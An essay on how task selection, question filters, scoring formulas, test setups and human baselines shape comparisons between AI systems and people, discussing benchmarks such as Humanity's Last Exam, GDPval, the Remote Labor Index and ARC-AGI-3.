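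The reply answers the claim that doing nothing might be a form of genius, since no ordinary programming language would give that result. Sensible choices may also agree about many systems, and researchers found in 2026 that three different reference models ranked AI systems almost alike. But AI systems often have similar strengths, so this does not guarantee agreement when they are compared with people. Neither a machine with space and physics built in nor one based on logic would be contrived, but the first would give more weight to the kind of world in which people grow up, while the second could favour a system that proves theorems but miscounts mugs.

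### Letting environments vote

*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (Alexander, 2019) proposes a way to compare agents without adding up their rewards. It treats each environment as a vote for whichever agent earns more in it. The size of the margin doesn't matter, so earning 10,000 more in an environment counts the same as earning 0.00001 more. Alexander defends this by pointing out that multiplying all the rewards in an environment by 10,000 wouldn't change the problem it poses.

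A majority vote of this kind would put GPT-5.1 ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 13 benchmarks to 4, and GPT-5.1's very poor result on the screen test would count as only one of its four losses. In the invented example, the machine and the person would tie 2–2. But majority votes can fail to produce a ranking. Suppose systems A, B and C finish in the order A, B, C on one task, B, C, A on another and C, A, B on a third. Then A beats B on two of the three tasks, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two.

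The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this problem is hard to avoid. When a finite number of voters rank at least three candidates, any method that produces a consistent ranking, respects unanimous preferences and compares any two candidates without regard to the others must let one voter decide the result. For intelligence, that would mean letting one environment decide how all agents rank. Alexander shows that this would be a poor test if nothing in the environment is left to chance, because a program that replayed a recording of an intelligent agent's moves would earn the same reward as the agent while ignoring everything that happened.

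Arrow's result applies only to a finite number of voters, and there are infinitely many environments. Alexander uses an ultrafilter, a mathematical object that specifies which groups of environments are large enough to win the vote. For every group, either that group or all the remaining environments must win, and the environments that two winning groups have in common must also form a winning group. These rules guarantee a consistent ranking of all agents, and some ultrafilters produce one without letting a single environment determine it.

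Alexander's method still requires choosing an ultrafilter, and different ones can rank the same two agents differently. Mathematicians have proved that suitable ultrafilters exist but that nobody can give an explicit example of one, so a tester could not use the method to rank a real person and a real AI system. Alexander considers the method unsuitable for people because it treats an agent as a program that stays the same in every environment, whereas people change as they move from one environment to the next.

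## Batteries that favour humans and batteries that favour AI systems

Leaving a task out of a battery gives it a weight of zero, so the people who choose the tasks can largely determine the result before anyone takes the test. Many choose tasks with a particular kind of result in mind. Some look for questions that people find easy and AI models get wrong, while others want questions so hard that neither current models nor most people can answer them. Even researchers who only want to sample ordinary paid work have built batteries that produce very different scores.

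### Questions that people find easy

SimpleBench has more than 200 multiple-choice questions about space and time, social situations and trick wording. Its makers describe it as a test on which people with a high-school education outperform the best models. Any test that fits this description puts people ahead by definition, and for a while SimpleBench did. Nine people averaged 83.7%. None of the first 13 models matched them, and OpenAI's o1-preview scored 41.7%. On a later leaderboard, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 76.4%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable then reached 81.9%. The team has since crossed out the statement on its website that people do better than every model.

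People's lead over Claude Fable was never secure, because the sample was only nine people. If one of them had scored 16 points lower, the human average would have equalled Fable's score. The earlier gap of 42 points was far too large for one person's score to explain.

Kelly and colleagues, at Google DeepMind and other parts of Google, used a more elaborate rule for *Humanity's First Exam*. They drew up a list of simple skills from social media posts showing elementary mistakes by new models, then wrote new questions for each skill. In May and June 2026 they gave each question to five models, four times each, and kept it only if at least one model got it wrong at least once. The question also had to be easy to explain, solvable by common sense or just by looking, and have "shock value", meaning that a wrong answer would seem absurd from a model that can do so much else.

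Kelly and colleagues then wrote variants of each question by changing names, the order of clauses or details of a picture, and again kept only those that at least one model had failed. They also dropped questions that too many people got wrong. Both filters favour people, because they remove questions that are easy for models or hard for people. The finished exam has 136 families of four questions, or 544 in all.

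Even so, the best models do better than people on single tries. The top five scored 96% to 98% on the 544 questions, against a human baseline of 90.8% on the 136 original ones. The variants were about as hard for models as the originals, so the comparison is probably fair. The scores are high partly because the filter used older models. Sixteen of the 18 models in the final results came out after Kelly and colleagues finished writing the questions.

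The models score lower when every mistake counts. Kelly and colleagues' strictest measure requires a model to answer all four questions in a family correctly on four tries each, for a total of 16 correct answers. The top five models average 85.8% on this measure. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scores highest, at 92.4%, while Claude Opus 5.5 falls from 91.2% on single tries to 63.0%. Claude would pass only about 23% of the families if its mistakes were spread evenly and at random, so its mistakes cluster on certain questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall comes from questions that a model got wrong on every one of six tries.

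The researchers did not test people this way. If a person had an independent 90.8% chance of success on each try, they would get 16 in a row right only about 21% of the time. The true figure is probably higher, because someone who has solved a puzzle once can usually solve it again, but it might still be below the models' 85.8%. The strict measure therefore shows how far models are from perfect reliability, but it does not show that they are less reliable than people.

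The mix of questions also affects the result, since adding pictures to the exam would help people and adding mathematics would help the models. People were least accurate on mathematics and on following rules with symbols (76%) and most accurate on pictures (84%). For models the order was reversed, with 98% on mathematics and symbols and 83% on pictures. The percentages are not directly comparable, because the human figures include questions that Kelly and colleagues later dropped, but the opposite orders are still informative.

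ARC Prize also requires that people can solve its puzzles. Its president, Greg Kamradt, goes further in Scientific American's *AI’s Achilles Heel*, where one of his definitions of AGI is that it will exist when nobody can come up with problems that humans can do and AI cannot. This is a demanding test of whether AI has caught up with people at every task, but it leaves out problems that AI can solve and people cannot. By the reverse rule, people would lack general intelligence as long as anyone could find one of those problems. A system could fail Kamradt's test because of a single kind of puzzle, even if it were far ahead of people at nearly everything else.

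### Questions that hardly anyone can answer

*Humanity's Last Exam* is a set of 2,500 questions by nearly 1,000 experts in many academic fields (Riemer and Peter, *AI is failing ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’*, 2026). One question asks how many paired tendons a particular hummingbird bone supports, and another asks for a translation of ancient Palmyrene script from a tombstone. The organisers tried every question on leading AI models and rejected the questions that a model could answer.

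When the exam came out in early 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1% and OpenAI's o1 8%. By January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro Preview had reached 38.3%. AI Stats, a website that collects benchmark results, lists a score of 64.7% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, but that model was allowed to use tools.

Riemer and Peter give no human score to compare with these. The questions require graduate-level knowledge, so a specialist might do well in one field and badly in nearly all the others. Most people would probably score close to zero and so also be "failing" by the standard applied to AI in 2025. o1's 8% may already have been better than most people could manage. The exam could still help show whether AI has overtaken humanity's experts as a group, provided that the right expert answered each question.

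### How a filter lowers the first score

The organisers' filter guaranteed that the first scores would be low, whatever the models knew. For example, in a subject with 1,000 questions, a model might always answer 800 correctly and have a one-in-twenty chance of guessing each of the other 200, so its average on the whole subject would be 81%. If the organisers tested the model and removed every question it got right, they would remove those 800 and about 10 lucky guesses, leaving about 190. On the finished exam, the model would guess again and score about 5%.

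In another subject the model knows nothing and guesses at all 1,000 questions, so it averages 5%. The filter removes the roughly 50 questions it guessed correctly, and on the remaining 950 the model again scores about 5%. The two exam scores are the same, although the model knows most of the first subject and none of the second.

More generally, if pᵢ is the model's chance of answering question i, its expected score on the filtered exam is roughly

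Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / Σ (1 − pᵢ).

This is a weighted average in which each question's weight is 1 − pᵢ, the chance that the model fails it. The filter therefore has the same effect as shifting weight towards the questions that the model is more likely to fail.

Removing the questions that a model can answer can create a gap between two equally good systems. Suppose models A and B each answer 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, and B answers 100 of the 200 that A misses. If the test keeps only those 200 questions, A scores zero and B scores 50%. People have the same advantage as B, because *Humanity's Last Exam* did not reject questions that people could answer. A filter against people would have the opposite effect. On a battery of all the multiplications that people get wrong in their heads, people would score zero and a pocket calculator would get full marks.

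The filters help to explain why one exam started at 8% and the other at almost 98%. *Humanity's Last Exam* rejected a question if any model answered it correctly, while *Humanity's First Exam* kept a question if the models got it wrong at least once in 20 tries (four by each of five models). A question that every model answers correctly 95% of the time would still have a 64% chance of passing the second filter. Kelly and colleagues accept that their questions expose blind spots and are not a fair sample of what people ask models every day. Error rates on everyday questions are therefore likely to be lower than on the exam.

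Riemer and Peter argue that the rising scores on *Humanity's Last Exam* show only that models have got better at the kinds of questions it contains, partly because developers prepare for benchmarks. Later models were not used in the filter, so, like model B, they may also score higher partly because their gaps are in different places. But a score of 64.7% means answering more than 1,600 questions that the earlier models had all got wrong, which is a substantial achievement, even with tools. That score still does not show how the model would do on an ordinary set of graduate-level questions, which would include many that the filter removed.

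### Text and pictures in one IQ test

The choice of questions can decide the result even if nobody chose them with AI in mind. Sherif Abdelkarim and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, and elsewhere gave 18 language models an IQ test first published in 1996, with 14 sections covering words, numbers and pictures. Petrova (2026) reports the results in *Artificial intelligence models show massive gaps on traditional human intelligence tests*.

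The best models had an estimated IQ of about 125 on the text questions and about 103 on the pictures. On the usual bell curve, the first score is higher than about 95% of people's scores, and the second is higher than about 58%. A tester would therefore rate the same models well above average using only the text questions, but about average using only the pictures.

Scores differed even more between individual sections. In one, the models had to count the shapes of a certain kind hidden in a pattern of overlapping figures, and every model scored zero. In another, they had to find the rule behind a set of numbers and fill in the missing number, and none got more than 20% right. OpenAI's GPT-4 answered 79% of the verbal questions correctly but only 53% of the numerical ones.

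These figures come from a study of an earlier generation of AI, including GPT-4 and Microsoft's Bing Chat, and should not be used to judge models that now help to prove major theorems. The weakness with pictures has lasted longer. In Kelly and colleagues' study, mistakes in perceiving pictures made up 73% of wrong answers, and the largest causes were misjudging positions or directions and miscounting objects.

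### Samples of paid work

Tests of paid work are meant to measure useful work rather than puzzle-solving, but their results also differ widely. In February 2026, the best AI system matched or beat professionals on 74% of the tasks in GDPval, a battery of office work from OpenAI. The best score was 4% on the Remote Labor Index, a set of freelance projects from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI. Brand and Burnham (2026) compare the two tests in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* The tasks are very different, but the way of judging is similar and cannot explain most of the gap, since experts in both tests compare the AI system's work with a professional's.

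For GDPval, OpenAI took the nine industries that contribute most to the US economy and picked 44 occupations in which people do much of their work on a computer. Experts wrote 30 tasks for each occupation. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment maker has to prepare a quote from a price list. The tasks take professionals about seven hours on average, and the result is usually a text or an office file. The instructions contain all the information needed, except what a worker would look up online. According to *DAYJOB* (2026), a more recent benchmark of professional work, expert graders considered 89% of GDPval's 220 public tasks well specified.

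Gizmodo reported that the best of the first models, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professionals on 47.6% of those public tasks. The 74% in February 2026 was GPT-5.2 Pro's score. The judges preferred its work to the professional's in 60% of cases, considered the two equal in 14%, and preferred the professional's in the other 26%. Two equally good professionals would beat each other about equally often, so the model was already ahead on these tasks.

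Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* takes its 240 tasks from a collection of 550 finished projects by freelancers on the website Upwork. It leaves out physical work, projects in which the freelancer has to deal directly with a client, and those whose results take a long time to appear. Judges must also be able to assess each result by looking at it or listening to it, so most of the projects involve design, video, audio or 3D models. One project is a 3D model of a pair of earbuds with five animations, which took the freelancer a reported 60 hours. The average for all projects is about 29 hours.

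When the index came out in October 2025, the best system did acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects. The few successes were mainly in audio, image generation, report writing and looking up data. Reports and research make up much of GDPval, so the early systems were better at freelance work that resembles its tasks. By July 2026 the top score had risen to 15.8%, for Anthropic's Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The testers had also improved the software around the models, which may explain some of the increase.

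People have an unusual advantage on the Remote Labor Index. The human score is 100% by construction, because the original freelancer's work sets the standard and the organisers removed projects that were incomplete or below professional quality. A second freelancer with the same instructions would sometimes do worse, but nobody has measured how often. The freelancers were also experienced, with at least 2,000 hours of work on Upwork.

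Task length may not explain the gap between the two batteries, even though 29 hours is about four times as long as seven. The 480 tasks in APEX-Agents, a battery covering investment banking, consulting and corporate law, take experts only about two hours each, yet the best score in February 2026 was 30%, compared with 74% on GDPval. The makers of APEX-Agents revised the tasks with language models to make them harder for AI. They also put the necessary documents among many irrelevant ones, whereas a GDPval task comes with only what the worker needs. Brand and Burnham suspect that the tools the models had to use also lowered their scores.

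### The Berkeley battery

Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, Berkeley, tried to cover more of the economy in *Agents' Last Exam*. They used O*NET, a US government database of occupations, to list 55 fields in which people work mainly on computers. More than 250 experts helped build the battery, and many submitted projects that had taken them days or weeks. Programs check the results, and a system passes a task only if it gets full credit.

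The best system, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, passed 24.0% of the public tasks. PYMNTS reported this result under the headline *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks*. Yiyou Sun, one of the researchers, told an interviewer that they built the exam to check predictions that AI would surpass people in almost all jobs by 2027. But the researchers reported no score for people who had not seen the projects before, so the exam could not show whether AI did better or worse than a typical professional.

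The total also combines very different results across groups of tasks. Codex passed 38.1% of the easiest group and none of the hardest, where no system passed more than 2.6%. The researchers describe the easiest tasks as ones current systems can partly complete and the hardest as ones on which most score zero, so the low scores in the hardest group partly result from how they divided the tasks. Results also varied by field. With partial credit, two leading models averaged roughly 55% to 85% in computational mathematics and in agriculture and the environment, but less than 25% in education.

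Scores have risen quickly since. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a leaderboard for a revised set of 122 tasks, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon passes 45.9% of them and averages 77.4% with partial credit. Some of the increase from 24.0% could come from the change of tasks.

| Battery | Tasks | Typical human time | First top score | Latest top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Office work written by experts | 7 hours | 47.6% | 74% (February 2026) |
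| APEX-Agents | Banking, consulting and law, revised to be hard for AI | 2 hours | – | 30% (February 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | Finished freelance projects, mostly multimedia | 29 hours | 2.5% | 15.8% (July 2026) |
| Agents' Last Exam | Experts' past projects in 55 computer-based fields | Days or weeks | 24.0% | 45.9% (late 2026, revised tasks) |

The scores for GDPval and APEX-Agents are from February 2026 and exclude the much stronger models released later that year. Even a perfect score would not mean AI could take over the jobs. Brand and Burnham point out that a worker often has to find out what a client wants, ask questions and respond to feedback, whereas in these tests a system gets one set of instructions and produces one result for grading. They expect high scores to mean people will delegate more tasks to AI and spend more time planning and checking.

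All four batteries also leave out most physical work. Manual jobs therefore cannot explain a low score on any of them, and a high score is not evidence of the ability to do such jobs.

### Task length in different fields

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compares them with people by measuring each model's 50% time horizon. This is how long human professionals need for tasks that the model can complete on its own half the time. METR first measured time horizons on software and research tasks that took people between one second and 16 hours, according to its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025).

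According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, time horizons have grown exponentially in other fields too, but their length varies by field. METR expects the horizons for all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. If the horizons in two fields differed by two orders of magnitude, a model with a horizon of eight hours in one field would have a horizon of about five minutes in the other.

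Epoch AI, a research institute, gives examples of tasks that favour people and tasks that favour AI. On OSWorld, a set of simple computer tasks that take people a median of about 112 seconds, people scored about 73% and the best systems of the time a little over 40%. Yet AI systems could already quickly find information in texts that would take most people days to read. People would therefore have done better on a battery of short computer tasks, and AI on a battery of very long reading tasks. The claim that a model can do "eight-hour tasks" is incomplete unless it includes the kind of task.

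### Sampling from a stated population

A score is a share of some set of tasks, so a fair comparison has to begin by stating which set it is meant to represent. This is the population of tasks. It might be all the tasks that office workers in the United States did last year, each counted by the hours they spent on it. A tester could then draw tasks at random, or divide the population into groups, test each group and combine the results:

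S = (N₁p₁ + N₂p₂ + … + Nₖpₖ) / (N₁ + N₂ + … + Nₖ),

where each p is the score on one group of tasks and each N is the size of that group in the population.

Suppose an AI system passes 80% of programmers' tasks and 20% of teachers' tasks. It scores 50% on a battery with equal numbers of both. If there are four teachers for every programmer, weighting by the number of workers gives a score of 32%. If each programmer also earns twice as much as a teacher, weighting by total pay gives 40%. All three scores are correct, but they measure different things. An employer concerned with its wage bill might weight by pay, while someone interested in what most people do all day might weight by the number of workers.

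Researchers have begun to use databases of occupations to choose and check benchmark tasks. *TheAgentCompany* (2024), a benchmark set in a simulated company, criticises earlier test makers for basing tasks on their own computer use, which favours the work of computer scientists. Its designers started with the O*NET database and looked for jobs that many people do. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) compares existing benchmarks with the same database and finds that they contain too little management and legal work, although people do much of that work on computers.

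A battery that includes every field also needs enough tasks in each one, especially in fields that carry a large weight. The revised *Agents' Last Exam* covers all 55 of its fields, but it has 19 tasks in computing and mathematics and only two in law. Giving law more weight would not fully solve the problem, because with two tasks the pass rate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. If law made up 10% of the population and was weighted to match, the result of a single legal task would move the total by five percentage points.

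The tester must also choose tasks without looking at who can do them. If the tasks are filtered, publishing the results on the rejected ones can show the filter's effect. For example, suppose organisers collect 10,000 questions, reject the 7,500 that a model answers correctly and keep the other 2,500 for the exam. If the model later scores 8% on the exam, it has answered 200 of those questions correctly. Adding the 7,500 rejected questions brings its score to 77% of all the questions collected.

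A comparison also needs to state which population its human baseline represents, because nine volunteers, a few careful raters and an experienced freelancer represent different groups. Researchers could compare an AI system with a random sample of US accountants on a random sample of their work. But nobody has a list to sample from of everything people do with their minds, which includes comforting a friend, finding the way home and counting mugs as well as paid work.

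## How test conditions and scoring rules change the result

Even when a person and an AI system do the same tasks, which one scores higher may depend on what each can remember during the test, how many attempts each gets and how the tester scores their performance. The ARC-AGI-3 games are a good example because ARC Prize published its rules in detail and tested both people and models. The leading models scored below 1% when the games came out in March 2026. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in one test setup and 70.3% in another.

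### Games without instructions

Each of the 135 games is played on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move. Nothing happens between moves, so fast reflexes don't help. Players know which actions are available, but not what those actions do or how to win. In one game, which resembles a maze with guards, they have to work out the controls, the guards' movements and the goal by trial and error.

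Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine what the player learned earlier. Like the earlier ARC puzzles, the games require no language or facts about the world. The designers ran programs that pressed keys at random to find levels that a player could pass by luck. ARC Prize follows Chollet in treating intelligence as how efficiently someone learns, and measures this by counting actions.

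### The scoring formula

For each level that an AI system completes,

level score = (h / a)²,

where h is the number of actions in the human baseline and a is the number the system used. If the baseline is 10 actions and the system takes 100, the ratio is 0.1 and the score is 1%. A system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%. *ARC-AGI-3* justifies the squaring by pointing out that such a system would otherwise get half marks, which its designers thought too generous.

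Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level carries 1/15 of the weight and the last 5/15. A system that is faster than the baseline can score up to 115% on a level, but its score for the whole game cannot exceed the combined weight of the levels it completed.

Squaring can change whether a machine or a person scores higher. Suppose the machine finishes all five levels but takes twice the baseline number of actions on each, while the person matches the baseline on the first three levels and gets stuck on the fourth.

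| Scoring rule | Machine | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the levels completed | 100% | 40% |
| Ratio of actions, not squared | 50% | 40% |
| Ratio of actions, squared | 25% | 40% |

In official tests, ARC Prize also stops a model once it has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level. A model that needed 100 actions where people needed 10 would be stopped at 50 and score zero. The rule would lower its score on that level very little, but the model also couldn't play any later levels.

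*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that the formula ignores how much a system computes between moves. ARC Prize spent $18,817 on its best run of GPT-6 Astra, an earlier OpenAI model, or about $340 for each of the 55 games in the set. It paid people about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. A ranking by cost would put people well ahead, even after allowing for the many games they didn't finish.

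### What 100% means for people

ARC Prize recruited members of the public and tested them at a centre in San Francisco without mentioning AI. The 486 participants made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. They received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session and $5 more for each game they solved. They had one attempt at each game, and ARC Prize asked them to finish after 20 minutes and stopped them at 30. About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept it only if at least two of them completed every level.

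The human baseline for an ARC-AGI-3 level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. ARC Prize originally used the second-best player's count, but changed the rule because one lucky choice early in a level could produce a baseline that later players had little chance of matching (*Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*).

A level's baseline excludes people who get stuck on it. In one public game, only two of the 12 players finished the last level, so that level's baseline comes from those two. Players earned the $5 bonus for finishing a game, however many actions they used. They might have used fewer if ARC Prize had paid them to.

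ARC Prize announced that people could solve 100% of the games while the best AI systems scored below 1%. The human figure means that at least two people solved each game, whereas the AI figure is an average efficiency score. An average person would not score 100%. On the 25 public games, people solved the whole game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game records that the average tester would score 48%. LessWrong user momom2 estimated roughly 40% to 80% from published graphs.

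momom2 called the contrast between 100% and 1% "basically p-hacking", meaning that ARC Prize had chosen its measure to get a striking result. This is too harsh, because ARC Prize published its rules and the gap was real. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%, and although it played a harder set of games than the public ones, that is a very long way below 48%. The choice of baseline matters more once models improve. A system that scored 60% on the public games would be ahead of the average tester but would still seem to be 40 points short of human level.

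momom2 also objected that the caps hide any performance above the human level. GPT-6 Astra used 51.7% fewer actions per level than the baseline, on average. Without a cap, a level finished that quickly would score about 430%. A total of 100% therefore shows that a system has caught up with the baseline but not how far it has gone past it.

### One model, two scores

ARC Prize now reports results for two setups. The standard setup gives every model the same simple interface and lets it select notes to carry forward. The adapted setup uses features that each developer designed to manage the model's memory.

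| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | – |

Ranking models by their best published scores can mislead when the test setups differ. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that OpenAI's model was the first to reach 100%, and Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) gives 79% for Claude. On the standard setup, however, Claude leads by almost nine points. The technology site TNW made a similar mistake when GPT-6 Astra came out, comparing its 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* later explained that the fair comparison was 62.7% against 7.8%.

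OpenAI looked into the setup because GPT-5.6 Sol could solve open problems in mathematics but could hardly play these games. It found that the standard setup of the time deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the setup deleted the oldest part too. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise old material, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced only a sixth as much text.

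Memory made an even larger difference to GPT-6 Astra. The model scored 96.7% in the adapted setup with reasoning off, compared with 62.7% in the standard setup with reasoning at the maximum.

ARC Prize defends the standard setup as the fairest way to compare models from different companies. It also thinks a truly general system should be able to decide for itself what to write down. OpenAI replies that the adapted setup is closer to how people use its models, and that it trained them to work with access to their earlier reasoning. An identical interface may also suit some models better than others. According to The Decoder, one point in dispute is whether ARC Prize used an older type of interface that lacked features Claude's interface already had.

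The adapted setup is fairer for a comparison with people. The people in San Francisco remembered their plans from one move to the next, and a tester who made them forget would not have called the result a measure of human intelligence. The standard setup is still useful for testing how well a model performs when it has to rely on its own notes.

### Firestone's matched constraints

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone argued that researchers who compare people with machines often neglect the difference between performance and underlying ability, which he calls competence. He recommended putting people and machines under similar constraints before concluding that one has an ability the other lacks.

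Firestone suggested, among other things, giving programs that label pictures human limits. Tiny changes to a picture can make a program mislabel it even though people don't notice them. Some of this difference may come from the eye, because people see fine detail only at the centre of their gaze. Researchers who added a similar blur to their programs made altered pictures that fooled both the programs and people who saw the pictures for less than a tenth of a second.

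A tester can also put people under the same limits as the machine. A program that has to choose from a fixed list of labels can give answers that seem absurd, such as calling an abstract pattern a bagel, because it cannot answer "a pattern that looks a bit like a bagel". When Firestone and his colleague Zhenglong Zhou asked people to pick the label a machine would give, people chose the machine's label more often than chance would predict. Firestone also recommended adapting the task separately for people and machines, because the same materials may pose different problems for each.

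On ARC-AGI-3, people and models each faced a constraint that the other didn't. Models received each screen as text, while people saw coloured shapes. But the standard setup lets models keep written notes, and people had no notepad.

### Lampinen's nested sentences

Testing people and models under the same conditions can reverse a result. Researchers tested both on sentences with one clause inside another, such as "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are rusty." The verb "holds" has to agree with "man", although "cabinets" comes between them. Language models did worse than people on the hardest sentences, which suggested that they could not process nested grammar as people do. But the people had received instructions and a lot of training before the test, while the models had received neither.

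The original comparison set trained people against untrained models. In *Can language models handle recursively nested grammatical structures?* (2024), Andrew Lampinen of Google DeepMind made the conditions more alike by giving large models a short prompt with examples, though this was still much less training than the people had received. The models then did better than the people had, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced. Lampinen also reanalyzed the human data and found that people may have done no better than chance on the difficult sentences at first.

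The examples might have given the models the answers. Lampinen tested this by changing the vocabulary and sentence structures in the prompt, and the models still improved. This suggests the examples mainly showed the models what the task was, which the people already knew.

### Which adaptations give away the answer

ARC Prize also worries that someone designing a setup for its games can put so much of their own understanding into it that the score no longer measures the model's ability. To demonstrate this, ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human players' moves.

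Researchers at Duke University built a setup that lets a model write code to search its record of past moves. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without the setup. *ARC-AGI-3* treats this as evidence that such setups do not carry over to unfamiliar games. However, neither game was among the three that ARC Prize had asked designers to work on, so the 97.1% suggests that a setup can sometimes help with a game it was not built for. The result also shows that the model could play that game from text, without seeing coloured shapes.

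Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, describe a setup in which a model writes the rules of a game as a program, checks the program against what happens and uses it to plan. With two Claude models, this setup reached about 99% on the public games. It supplies a method of investigation that people had to find for themselves, though it does not contain the rules of any game. Zeng and colleagues also had a second model replay each game that scored below 80 and kept the better score, whereas people had only one attempt.

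An adaptation gives away the answer if it contains something the test requires the player to discover, such as the rules of a game or a winning sequence of moves. Keeping a model's reasoning from one move to the next doesn't give away the answer, because the setting contains no information about the games and would also work for writing a letter or planning a journey. GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% can therefore be fairly compared with the human baseline. Advice on how to investigate is harder to classify, and the fairest solution would be to give people the same advice.

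Testing a setup on new games will show whether it contains answers to specific games, but not whether it prepares a system for this kind of game in general. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner of ARC Prize's 2026 competition, in which teams build systems for hidden games, scored 72.56%. This is good evidence that the system can learn unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games, but weaker evidence about other kinds of unfamiliar problems, because the team knew what sort of games to expect.

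### The quality of human baselines

Few benchmarks come with as much information about their human baselines as ARC-AGI-3. *HumanVQA* (2026) examined 101 reports on benchmarks for models that work with images. Only 49 gave a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit. In *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (2025), Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines and concluded that the usual methods were not rigorous or well documented enough to support reliable claims that AI had surpassed people.

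How researchers choose and test people can decide the result of a comparison with AI. Someone who translates a page with a dictionary and an hour to spare will do better than the same person with neither. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) proposes standards for testing people in such comparisons. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology, covers the number of people tested, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them and what resources they could use.

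A human baseline can make people look worse than they are. Collins (2024), in *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive*, cites a study that compared ChatGPT with doctors who answered medical questions on Reddit. Independent raters judged 78% of ChatGPT's answers good or very good, compared with 22% of the doctors'. But doctors' replies to strangers on a forum are a poor guide to what they would tell patients in a clinic.

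In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner argues that critics of AI often judge machines against an inflated idea of what people can do, and that they examine human performance much less sceptically than machine performance.

Even with a good human baseline, a higher AI score shows only that the AI did better than certain people on certain questions. In 2024 the journal *Nature* ran the headline "AI now beats humans at basic tasks", based on benchmarks for abilities such as reading comprehension. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell replied in *"AI now beats humans at basic tasks": Really?* that a benchmark named after a general ability does not necessarily measure that ability. For instance, a model may have seen the questions in training, or its score may not predict how well it reads outside the test.

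### Average person, expert or group

The same score can be above, level with or below the human level, depending on which people the AI system is compared with. Suppose a system answers 70% of a set of legal questions correctly. If ordinary adults average 30% and lawyers average 70%, the system is far ahead of the average adult and level with the average lawyer.

The tester might instead count a question as solved by people if anyone in a group of ten ordinary adults gets it right. If each of them has a 30% chance on every question and their mistakes are unrelated, the group's score is

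1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97%.

The system is now far behind, although nobody in the group is likely to score much above 30% alone. If the tester required two of the ten people to answer each question correctly, as ARC Prize does when choosing games, about 85% of the questions would still qualify.

On the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, the result depends on whether a model is compared with the average tester or with the testers as a group. The LessWrong post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* calculates that the average tester solved at most 53% of the 120 puzzles in one private set, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had passed this level. But each puzzle had been solved by at least two people, so the testers as a group scored 100%, and the model was still well below that.

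A group baseline is reasonable for deciding whether people can solve a puzzle at all, or whether AI could replace a whole team. But if the tester pools the best answers of ten people, a fair comparison would also pool the best answers of ten AI systems, or ten attempts by one system.

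## Whether one common ability lies behind the scores

The choice of tasks would matter less if scores on different tasks rose and fell together. If people ranked in the same order on arithmetic, vocabulary and puzzles, every choice of these tasks and their weights would produce the same overall ranking.

Something close to a single common ability does lie behind people's test scores. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one kind of mental test tended to do well on others. He proposed that each score depends on a single general factor, *g*, and on something specific to that test. He concluded that the choice of tests hardly matters if they are numerous and varied, because the specific parts tend to cancel out.

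The arithmetic supports him. A correlation of 0 means that two sets of scores are unrelated, and 1 means that they rise and fall in perfect step. If every pair of tests has a correlation of r, two batteries of n tests each, with no test in common, have a correlation of

R = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r).

When the correlation r between individual tests is 0.5, two tests often rank the same two people in opposite order. Two batteries of ten such tests correlate at 0.91, and two batteries of 40 correlate at 0.98, so they rank people almost identically.

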